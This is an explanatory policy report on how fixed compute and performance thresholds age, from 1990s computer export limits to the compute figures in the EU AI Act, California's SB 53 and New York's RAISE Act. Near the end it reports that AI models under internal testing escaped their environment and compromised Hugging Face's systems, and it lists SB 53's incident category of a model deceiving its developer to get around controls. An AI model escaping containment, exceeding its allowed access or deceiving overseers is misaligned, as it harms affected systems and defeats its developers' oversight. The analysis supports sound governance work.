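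The Act also required the department to monitor foreign availability continuously. If foreign suppliers could provide comparable goods in sufficient quantity and quality, the department had to drop its licence requirement, unless the President decided it was needed for national security. This test suited computers badly. By the late 1990s American companies made most of the fast chips, so a chip could be on sale all over the world without being "foreign".

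A bill discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000 would have added a separate test for mass-market products and let companies freely export those that met it to almost anyone. The Senate passed a similar bill by 85 votes to 14 in September 2001, but it did not become law.

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) found in *Building on the Basics* that the government reviewed the computer limits infrequently and tended to wait until companies had complained a great deal. They recommended a review at least every twelve months.

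In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues thought the government could no longer control computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and they expected that figure to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. The civilian limit for China stayed at 7,000 until August 1999. If the forecast was right, widely available computers had passed the limit between one and a half and almost three years before it changed. Goodman and colleagues also counted a computer as uncontrollable only once it had a mature market, which could take up to two years from its introduction. A company might therefore have waited nearly five years after launching a computer to sell it freely to civilian buyers in China.

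The government then began to revise the limits more often. GAO counted three revisions between 1993 and July 1999, and the President announced three more in the next 18 months. The limits for China stopped lagging behind the market. The limit of 28,000 MTOPS was in force by October 2000, some months before officials expected the eight-processor servers it was meant to allow. But frequent changes by one country annoyed others, and after a later increase the European Union formally complained that the United States had not consulted it.

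Even after officials had decided on a new threshold, companies had to wait for it to take effect. The dates below come from the rules of the Bureau of Export Administration and its successor, from McLoughlin and Fergusson, and from the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012).

| Change | Announced, proposed or agreed | Rule appeared or took effect | Delay |
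|---|---|---|---|
| Four-tier reform | October 6, 1995 | January 25, 1996 | 16 weeks |
| Notice level of 6,500 MTOPS | July 26, 1999 | January 23, 2000 | 26 weeks |
| Tier 3 limit of 28,000 MTOPS | August 30, 2000 | October 13, 2000 | 6 weeks |
| Notice level of 28,000 MTOPS | August 30, 2000 | February 26, 2001 | 26 weeks |
| Tier 3 limit of 190,000 MTOPS | January 2, 2002 | March 5, 2002 | 9 weeks |
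| APP limit of 0.75 WT | April 2005 | April 24, 2006 | about a year |
| Wassenaar's changes of 2011 | December 2011 | July 2, 2012 | about 7 months |

The two rows for 28,000 MTOPS show how much of the delay came from Congress. The President announced both changes on the same day, but the department could change only the licence limit by itself. Even the 60-day wait that applied later could run longer, because the U.S. Code excludes days when either house has adjourned for the final time in a session. President Bush sent Congress his report on APP on February 3, 2006, and the rule took effect 80 days later.

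International agreement took up most of the year needed to introduce APP. Wassenaar members approve changes by consensus at a meeting each December, so an American proposal made in April had to wait eight months. Changes to APP limits have followed this calendar since. If a new chip appears just after a December meeting, officials have to wait a year for the next one, and then for national governments to change their rules. If that second step takes seven months, as it did in 2012, the total delay is 19 months. Ordinary chips improving at 32 per cent a year would be 55 per cent faster by then.

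Reviews also missed some older thresholds. In December 1993 the State Department exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special review of certain licence applications. While the general level for national security controls was 260 MTOPS, the exemption spared machines between the two figures. Once the general level rose above 500, the exemption had no effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" the 500 figure as the department kept raising the general level.

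### An index that Commerce never used for computers

Section 5(g) of the 1979 Act, headed "Indexing", offered a way to avoid much of this. It allowed the Commerce Secretary to issue regulations that raised the performance levels for controlled goods every year. Any product below the new level would then come off the list, unless another department objected and the Secretary agreed to keep it there. Officials who wanted to keep controlling a product would therefore have had to make the case for it, whereas under an ordinary review an old limit stays until somebody makes the case for changing it.

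But the clause made annual increases optional. It said the regulations "may, where appropriate" provide for them, and Congress specified neither a rate nor a way to calculate one. The Commerce Department seems never to have used the clause for computers. Officials negotiated the limits of the early 1990s with Japan, and later limits followed presidential announcements or Wassenaar agreements. *Building on the Basics* also criticized infrequent reviews and outdated limits, which would make little sense if the limits had been rising every year.

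For much of the period the Act was not in force. It expired in August 1994, Congress revived it in November 2000, and it lapsed again in August 2001, according to the *Principal Statutory Authority for the Export Administration Regulations* (2007). Presidents kept the export rules in effect under emergency powers. The lapses need not have prevented automatic increases, since officials kept changing the limits by regulation throughout.

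What would an index have done? Suppose the department had raised the civilian limit for China by 32 per cent every January, starting from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996. After t increases, the limit would have been

7,000 × 1.32^t

The rate comes from figures for 2000 to 2004, but an official in 1996 could have estimated a similar one. Goodman and colleagues expected the uncontrollable level to rise from between 4,000 and 5,000 in mid-1995 to more than 16,000 by the end of the decade, growth of roughly a third a year.

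| January of | Indexed limit (MTOPS) | Actual limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 1998 | 12,200 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 16,100 | 7,000 |
| 2000 | 21,300 | 12,300 |
| 2002 | 37,000 | 85,000, then 190,000 from March |

In the late 1990s, the index would have spared companies the long wait for a review. After 2000, it would have kept the limit far below the one officials chose, because they were following servers with more and more processors, while the index followed the speed of single chips. An index based on servers would have risen faster. Officials who use an index therefore still have to decide what to measure, but only once.

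The indexed limit would also have passed 10,000 MTOPS in January 1998. Some of the strategic uses in *Building on the Basics*, such as detecting submarines and defending ships against missiles, began at about that speed. Under the clause, the Defense Department could have objected to releasing those computers, but only if it noticed in time.

### Was the definition of a supercomputer ever tied to the frontier?

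In June 1991, the American and Japanese governments finished talks on how to apply their 1984 agreement. In *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, Fitzwater (1991) announced that a supercomputer was any computer above 195 MTOPS. The governments used this number rather than defining a supercomputer as one of the fastest machines of its day, as the word suggests. They would consult each other before either allowed a sale to a country that worried them.

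That number may once have described the frontier fairly well, since McLoughlin and Fergusson put pre-1990s supercomputers in the low hundreds of MTOPS. But neither the 1991 statement nor the 1994 rule provided for automatic updates as faster machines appeared, so each change required new negotiations. The United States tried to move to 2,000 on its own in 1993, and the two governments settled on 1,500 only after Japan protested. The 1996 reform then dropped the word "supercomputer" from American rules, which left no definition to link to the frontier.

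The 1994 rule did contain one automatic link, but it was to other legal thresholds. For some countries, the speed of computer that companies could sell under special licence procedures depended on either the supercomputer definition or a separate limit for nuclear controls. When the Bureau of Export Administration raised those two figures, the linked ones rose too. Such links prevent the kind of omission that left the 500-MTOPS exemption in place for years, but if the main threshold is updated late, so is everything linked to it.

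The United States and Japan eventually tried an index for supercomputers, but in a trade agreement rather than an export control. Since 1987, Japan had followed special procedures when its public bodies bought supercomputers above a set speed. The Japanese embassy told the US government that this threshold would be 50 teraflops from April 2014 (Yamanouchi, 2014), and it stayed there for more than five years. Japan then raised it to 2,000 teraflops from December 23, 2019, and scheduled increases of 20 per cent for each of the next two years, to 2,400 and then 2,880 (Government of Japan, 2019).

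The schedule let both governments and manufacturers know the threshold two years ahead, without further letters. Its rate of 20 per cent a year was modest. The jump from 50 to 2,000 teraflops was equivalent to growth of about 90 per cent a year since 2014, and would have taken 20 years at the scheduled rate. The two governments also limited the schedule to two increases. After the second, the threshold would stay at 2,880 teraflops until they exchanged new letters. They agreed to review the threshold in 2022 and consider whether to keep the rate or choose another based on international supercomputer rankings, which would have linked the threshold to the fastest machines.

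## Why does a fixed number lose its meaning?

The computer limits of the 1990s went out of date because chips got faster and buyers linked them together. AI thresholds face the same two pressures. They also lose meaning because developers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations, some of a model's ability comes from work the number doesn't count, and companies design products to fall just below the threshold.

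### Cheaper operations and bigger budgets

A dollar buys more computing every year. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips grew by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 36 to 66 per cent. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) gave an earlier, lower estimate.

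If operations per dollar grow by 49 per cent a year, the cost of a given number of operations falls tenfold in about 5.8 years, compared with about seven years at the rate Heim and Koessler cited. At 30 per cent a year, it would take almost nine. At any of these rates, a threshold meant to spare small companies gradually starts to cover them (over-coverage).

Rising spending does more than falling compute prices to push models over a fixed threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. These figures are roughly consistent with a 1.49-fold yearly gain in compute per dollar, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. Measured in orders of magnitude, about three-quarters of the growth comes from spending. For the broader group of notable models, Epoch AI's *Data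 on AI Models* (2025) reported that training compute had grown an average of 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

At a growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest training runs become ten times larger in 17 months. If lawmakers set a threshold at the size of the largest run, a company that always trains with a tenth of the leader's compute will cross it 17 months later, and a company with a hundredth will cross it after 34 months. Actual growth is less regular. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

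### More capability from each operation

Developers also get better results from the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This rise in algorithmic efficiency causes under-coverage, because a capability that once required a training run above the threshold later requires only a run below it.

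In the best-known estimate of the rate, published in 2024, Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.83-fold fall each year. Most newer estimates are higher. Anson Ho reviewed the research in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and put the rate at about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold.

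The range is wide partly because there is little data. Developers often don't disclose training compute, and models soon score near the maximum on most tests, so few tests stay useful for long. One common method is to choose a level of performance, find successive models that reached it with less compute, and fit a line through them. With only a handful of models on each line, one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this figure to warn against reading such comparisons literally.

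The estimated rate also depends on how efficient the first model was. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. It estimates a rate of 16-fold a year using the median across capability levels, and about 60-fold when the levels are weighted by judgement. A commenter on LessWrong objects that the high figures depend on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. This makes the next model at the same level look like a large advance. The objection is a fair one to treating 60-fold as the pace of new ideas. But if lawmakers base a threshold on the compute the first developer used, including any waste, the faster catch-up rate determines how quickly the threshold becomes outdated.

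Some improvements help large runs more than small ones, so a single rate of progress is misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the total efficiency gain exceeds 20,000-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, and developers with small budgets gain less. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that at a fixed 10^18 operations, efficiency doubled only about every 13 months. A weakness of the 2025 paper is that its experiments stopped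 at 10^18 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the scale to which it extrapolates.

Ho thinks that better training data, including text written by other models, may account for much of the measured progress. Researchers usually don't count the compute used to produce such data, so a model trained on it looks more efficient than it would if they did.

Even figures that agree may do so by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates of halving time: eight months, from Ho and colleagues' estimate of training compute; six months, a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; and seven and a half months, from the prices that companies charge for using models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given test performance fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and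 cheaper hardware, they attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. That rate describes the cost of running a model, which can fall even if the cost of training one does not.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

Suppose a capability first takes 10^26 operations, the compute it needs halves every h months, and every developer can use the improved methods. After t months, the capability takes

10^26 × 2^(−t/h)

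A tenfold fall requires about 3.32 halvings, because 2^3.32 is about 10. If each halving takes eight months, a developer can reach the capability with 10^25 operations after about 27 months. The table repeats the calculation for one slower and two faster rates.

| Source of the rate | Halving time | Fall per year | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, at small scale | 13 months | 1.9-fold | 43 months | 2.8 × 10^25 |
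| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 27 months | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 12 months | 10^24 |
| MIRI's highest estimate | 2 months | 64-fold | 7 months | 2.4 × 10^22 |

The faster rates are hard to believe over long periods. A tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and Ho doubts that changes in algorithms alone could explain that. MIRI expects a gain of about 20-fold over the next year, with a range from twofold to 200-fold. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed to train a model with a given capability would fall from the Californian threshold to the European one in under four years.

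How long a fixed threshold keeps covering a capability also depends on how much compute the capability first required. If it first took 5 × 10^26 operations and that requirement halves every eight months, a threshold of 10^26 would keep covering new models with the capability for about 19 months. If it first took just over 10^26, the threshold would miss new models with the capability almost at once.

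### Should the line go up or down?

Cheaper computing is a reason to raise a compute threshold, which would otherwise cover companies that lawmakers meant to spare, but rising efficiency is a reason to lower it, since dangerous models would otherwise fall below it. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter essay, gives both as reasons to doubt that any compute threshold can last.

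The table shows how widely a threshold that starts at 10^26 varies depending on which of these pressures it is adjusted for. The first row rises 49 per cent a year, in line with performance per dollar. The second rises fivefold a year, in line with the largest runs, and the third falls with the eight-month halving time.

| Purpose | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
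| Keep the cost of a covered run the same | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^26 |
| Cover only the largest runs | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^28 |
| Keep covering the same capability | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

After two years, the threshold that keeps the cost constant is 18 times the one that keeps covering the same capability. After four years, it is 315 times as high. By then, a threshold left at 10^26 is too low to keep the cost constant and too high to keep covering the same capability.

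If efficiency improves 2.83-fold a year and a dollar buys 49 per cent more computation each year, the two trends together cut the price of training a model with a given capability about 4.2-fold a year. If such a model first cost $70 million to train, an equally capable one would cost about $3.9 million after two years and $220,000 after four. By then, small companies and perhaps some individuals could afford to train a model that lawmakers had associated with the largest companies. A regulator who wanted to cover that model would have to include the small developers that the original threshold spared.

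California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows the limits of adjusting for price alone. The bill started with a threshold of 10^26 operations and later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. As computing got cheaper, a training run would have needed more operations to reach that cost, so the effective threshold would have risen automatically. But the cost condition would not have lowered the threshold as methods improved.

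In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers how efficiency gains would affect an international ban on training runs above a set size. He cites estimates of efficiency growth from three- to 60-fold a year and concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the limit and also restrict some research. Otherwise, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and no limit on compute could be enforced. For scale, one Nvidia H100 chip running for a year at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. If progress continued at the eight-month rate, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would come within reach of that one chip after eight to nine years.

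### Large runs from small pieces

A developer can also divide a training run among chips at several sites. In the most common method, each site holds a copy of the model and processes a share of the training data. The sites then exchange and combine the corrections they have calculated, and continue from the same updated model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from volunteers who pool computers over the internet.

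Large companies already do this. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data centre buildings. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company had to train GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single one was big enough. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* designs a run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres and at most five days to a 100-day run.

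That design depends on dedicated cables, because the sites exchange corrections every few seconds. Over home internet connections, it would take about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site complete up to 500 training steps between exchanges, which cuts traffic by up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) reported that Google had used a newer version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, with bandwidth that ordinary connections between data centres could provide.

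The largest training run over the public internet so far is much smaller than frontier runs. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with participants who could join or leave freely. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, and they compressed the data they sent each other more than 146-fold. By the 6 × N × D formula, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total. The model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text.

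The computation used to train models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that rate, a run would reach 10^25 operations about a year after Covenant-72B and 10^26 after about 21 months. Epoch AI doubts that internet training projects will catch up with the frontier this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough chips. But a project can reach a fixed threshold without reaching the frontier. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the European threshold.

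Splitting a run also wastes some compute. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a third, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as many operations as one. Efficiency gains could make up for this. At the eight-month rate, a network the size of Folding@home could achieve a capability that first took 10^26 operations after about 18 months, or 39 months if the network needed six times the compute.

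How this affects a threshold depends on what the threshold measures. Dividing a run of 10^26 operations among ten sites doesn't change the total, so a threshold on training compute still covers the model, but a threshold on single chips, clusters or data centres may not. President Biden's 2023 order had a threshold for data centres of 10^20 operations a second, in addition to its threshold for models, as Caputo notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Four data centres just below that speed, working at 30 per cent of their peak, could together complete a run of 10^27 operations in 100 days. Clusters caused the same kind of under-coverage in the 1990s.

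A training threshold can also be harder to enforce when a developer splits training across chips rented from several cloud companies, because none of them sees the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this with dividing a large sum of money into transactions small enough that banks don't have to report them. Barnett suggests that governments could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or limit their memory, though lowering the size would mean more intrusive inspections.

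### Work that the number leaves out

For several years, most progress came from larger pre-training runs. OpenAI increased pre-training about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Companies have since put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well. This can improve a model greatly without a larger pre-training run. If GPT-5 had continued the trend of earlier GPT models, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, it probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025).

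Epoch AI's index of model capabilities gives some idea of the effect. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. After OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, the best score on the index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Ho cites an estimate that the early reasoning models improved results on some mathematics and science tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Nobody has a reliable growth rate for post-training itself, because companies publish too little about it. Caputo argued in January 2025 that laws based on scale would no longer be suitable if pre-training stopped driving progress. That has happened only in part. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that gains increasingly came from later techniques, but that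 larger pre-training runs still helped.

A legislator can reduce this problem by counting reinforcement learning, but still has to decide whose computation to include. The software company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor added further pre-training and then large-scale reinforcement learning. A rule that counted only Cursor's own operations would miss all those Moonshot used to develop the original model. The legislator also has to decide whether to count experiments. Epoch AI found that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, final training runs made up only a small share of spending on research computing.

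Distillation also weakens the link between a model's capability and its own training compute. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it doesn't have to learn everything from scratch. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10^26 operations, the distilled model would take 3 × 10^24 and fall below both the American and European thresholds. Ho thinks distillation probably matters less for the most advanced models, since somebody has to train the stronger model first. It mainly causes thresholds to miss the models that follow.

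Computation at the time of use is the hardest part to include, because much of it happens after release and the user often decides how much to buy. A reasoning model generally does better on difficult problems when given more time. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that giving a model 100 times as much computation when it answers brings the same improvement as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data on reinforcement learning is thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. Even if Ord's ratio is too high, a training threshold does not distinguish a model that answers in a second from the same model working for a day.

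Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor how people use models if running the models for longer could make them dangerous. If that required a great many chips, only operators of large clusters could do it, and governments could find those operators more easily.

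### Products built to fit under the line

A threshold can become outdated faster once companies plan around it. Chips and algorithms improve over years, but a company can design its next product to fall just below a new threshold. Nvidia, for example, designed chips for China to fit below American export limits. The threshold then covers too few products, because those just below it can do nearly everything that those just above it can.

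A model developer would give up very little by staying just below a threshold of 10^26 operations. A training run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations is only 1 per cent smaller than one of 10^26, and the resulting models would be almost equally good. The developer could still improve its models while staying below the threshold. If it used 9 × 10^25 operations for every new model while its methods became 2.83 times as efficient each year, after two years its model would match one that needed 7.2 × 10^26 operations with the original methods. It could also use the computation it saved to run experiments, or to give the model more computation when it is used.

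A regulator would find it hard to tell whether a developer had trained a smaller model to avoid a rule or for other reasons. Smaller models are cheaper to use, and OpenAI chose a smaller training run for GPT-5 because it expected better results from post-training.

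## Do the compute thresholds in AI laws still catch the right models?

The AI laws now in force use fixed thresholds, so all of these pressures apply to them. Governments adopted two main figures, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, between 2023 and 2025.

| Rule | Training compute | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, 2023 | Above 10^26, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
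| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Above 10^23, under the Commission's guidelines | Can generate language, images or video | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25 | The Commission can add or exempt individual models | In force |
| California's SB 53, lighter duties | Above 10^26 | None | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 53, heavier duties | Above 10^26 | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
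| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Above 10^26 | Computing cost above $100 million | Signed in December 2025, with changes |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Above 10^25 | Large developers only | Proposal |

The changes to New York's law brought it closer to California's, and Illinois has a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states together because all three legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of these laws regulates hardware directly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws put duties only on developers, whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

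Three bills in Congress would go further than the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, who published an outline on November 19. It would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is one such input, so a compute figure could be used to limit training as well as to determine when duties apply.

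Any fixed compute threshold that Congress wrote into a bill like the SAFE AI Act would be well out of date by the time it took effect. Most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 11 times larger by then. At the eight-month halving time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about a fifth over the same period.

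### What each law counts

According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. Developers that exceed only the compute threshold have to publish less. Press coverage often misses this distinction. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, for instance, describes a law for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which leaves out smaller companies that train a model above the compute threshold.

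California's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It still leaves out some work, because the developer of a distilled model counts only that model's own training. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

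In Europe a developer can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. California's threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so officials have no such discretion, and a model at 9 × 10^25 operations is outside SB 53 however capable it is.

The Commission's guidelines also include a rule of thumb that a company becomes responsible for somebody else's model if modifying it takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model of 3.6 × 10^25 operations in the earlier example, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Few companies use that much compute to adapt a model, so in most cases the duties stay with the original developer.

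### How many models are above the thresholds?

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 operations. The first was GPT-4, in March 2023, and developers announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would reach roughly 65 to 70 by the end of 2026, which is probably an underestimate because training budgets have grown.

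The European threshold now covers several times the 10 to 20 leading models that Erben and colleagues thought it should identify. Many of the others are older models that their developers have replaced. How serious this over-coverage is depends on how much work each extra model creates. A developer that has already tested a stronger model can reuse many of the same methods on a weaker one, but a company whose only model is just above the threshold has to build everything from scratch.

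Far fewer models are known to be above 10^26. The projection of about 30 such models by 2027 assumed that leading developers would keep enlarging their training runs, but at least one has often chosen not to.

All these counts depend on estimates, because most developers don't publish their models' training compute. Epoch AI prefers figures from the developer, and otherwise calculates the total from parameters and tokens or from hardware. If the developer has disclosed none of these, it can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is better known. Epoch AI treats even its more confident estimates as accurate only to within a factor of about three, so a model it estimates at 2 × 10^26 could well be below California's threshold.

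Another weakness of estimating compute from test scores is that it assumes a strong model took a lot of compute. The estimates will be too high for models from efficient developers, so a count of models above 10^26 will include some that were trained with less.

The number format adds another source of error. An Nvidia H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the laws count both kinds equally. In the LessWrong thread that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov explains that he had guessed an initial training run of 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series, or about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of computing. After Anthropic's disclosure in December, he revised this to about 25,000 chips and 16-bit arithmetic. Assume that the chips ran for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak:

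- 50,000 chips × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = 3.1 × 10^26 operations
- 25,000 chips × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = 7.8 × 10^25 operations

Two changes, each by a factor of two, lower the estimate of the model's training compute from three times California's threshold to below it. Both estimates are guesses, even though Nesov had followed the subject closely.

### Frontier models below 10^26

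Sam McCandlish prompted this revision by disclosing that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. IT之家 adds that some took considerably fewer, and that he thinks outsiders had generally overestimated what Claude models needed. Developers usually keep these totals secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish accepted that publishing the information would have some downside for Anthropic, but thought the issue had become important enough to justify it.

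According to backslashN, a later post clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. SB 53 counts those stages too, so as far as an outsider can tell, the models are below the Californian threshold.

Anthropic has not said which models they are. Nesov thinks the group probably includes Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0. He thinks the stronger Mythos and Fable models probably took more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 may have too. If he is right, the threshold still catches Anthropic's most powerful systems but misses the tier just below them.

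He also doubts that models trained with less compute than the threshold already have the most dangerous capabilities. Suppose that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods are three times as efficient. A developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. But 10^26 is exactly the threshold, so one more improvement in methods would let a developer match Fable 5.0 with less compute than the threshold.

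Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations, but it has to publish transparency reports only for models above that threshold. A company with one such model and five smaller ones would have to publish reports only when it releases the largest. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but a less willing company could release a model that is close to the frontier and below the threshold without publishing a report on it.

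California's legislators caused this when they amended the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits and excluded models that don't meet the compute threshold (California Assembly, 2025). But California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models "developed by smaller companies or that are behind the frontier" may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

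The gap predicted in that finding involved small companies and trailing models, but a different gap opened first. The models McCandlish described come from one of the largest developers, and some of them advanced the frontier. A legislature could cover them without affecting any small company by dropping the compute test for companies above the revenue threshold.

The disclosure also affects hardware controls. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal that would make advances in training methods public on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If developers can train frontier models with less computing than Plan A assumes, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter infers that secret projects would be easier, so an agreed pause could not last as long. How much this matters depends on Nesov's question about where dangerous capabilities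 begin. Under the assumptions used above, a run of 10^26 operations still occupies about 32,000 H100 chips for three months, and an installation that large is hard to hide.

### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledges this in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

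Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement provisions and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

McCandlish blames the compute threshold. By IT之家's account, he said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the incident outside the law. That may be part of the explanation, since a model below the threshold isn't a frontier model under SB 53, and OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of the models involved. But a developer owes the state an incident report only if two conditions are met. The model has to be a frontier model, and the event has to be a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

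- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the values of its parameters), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

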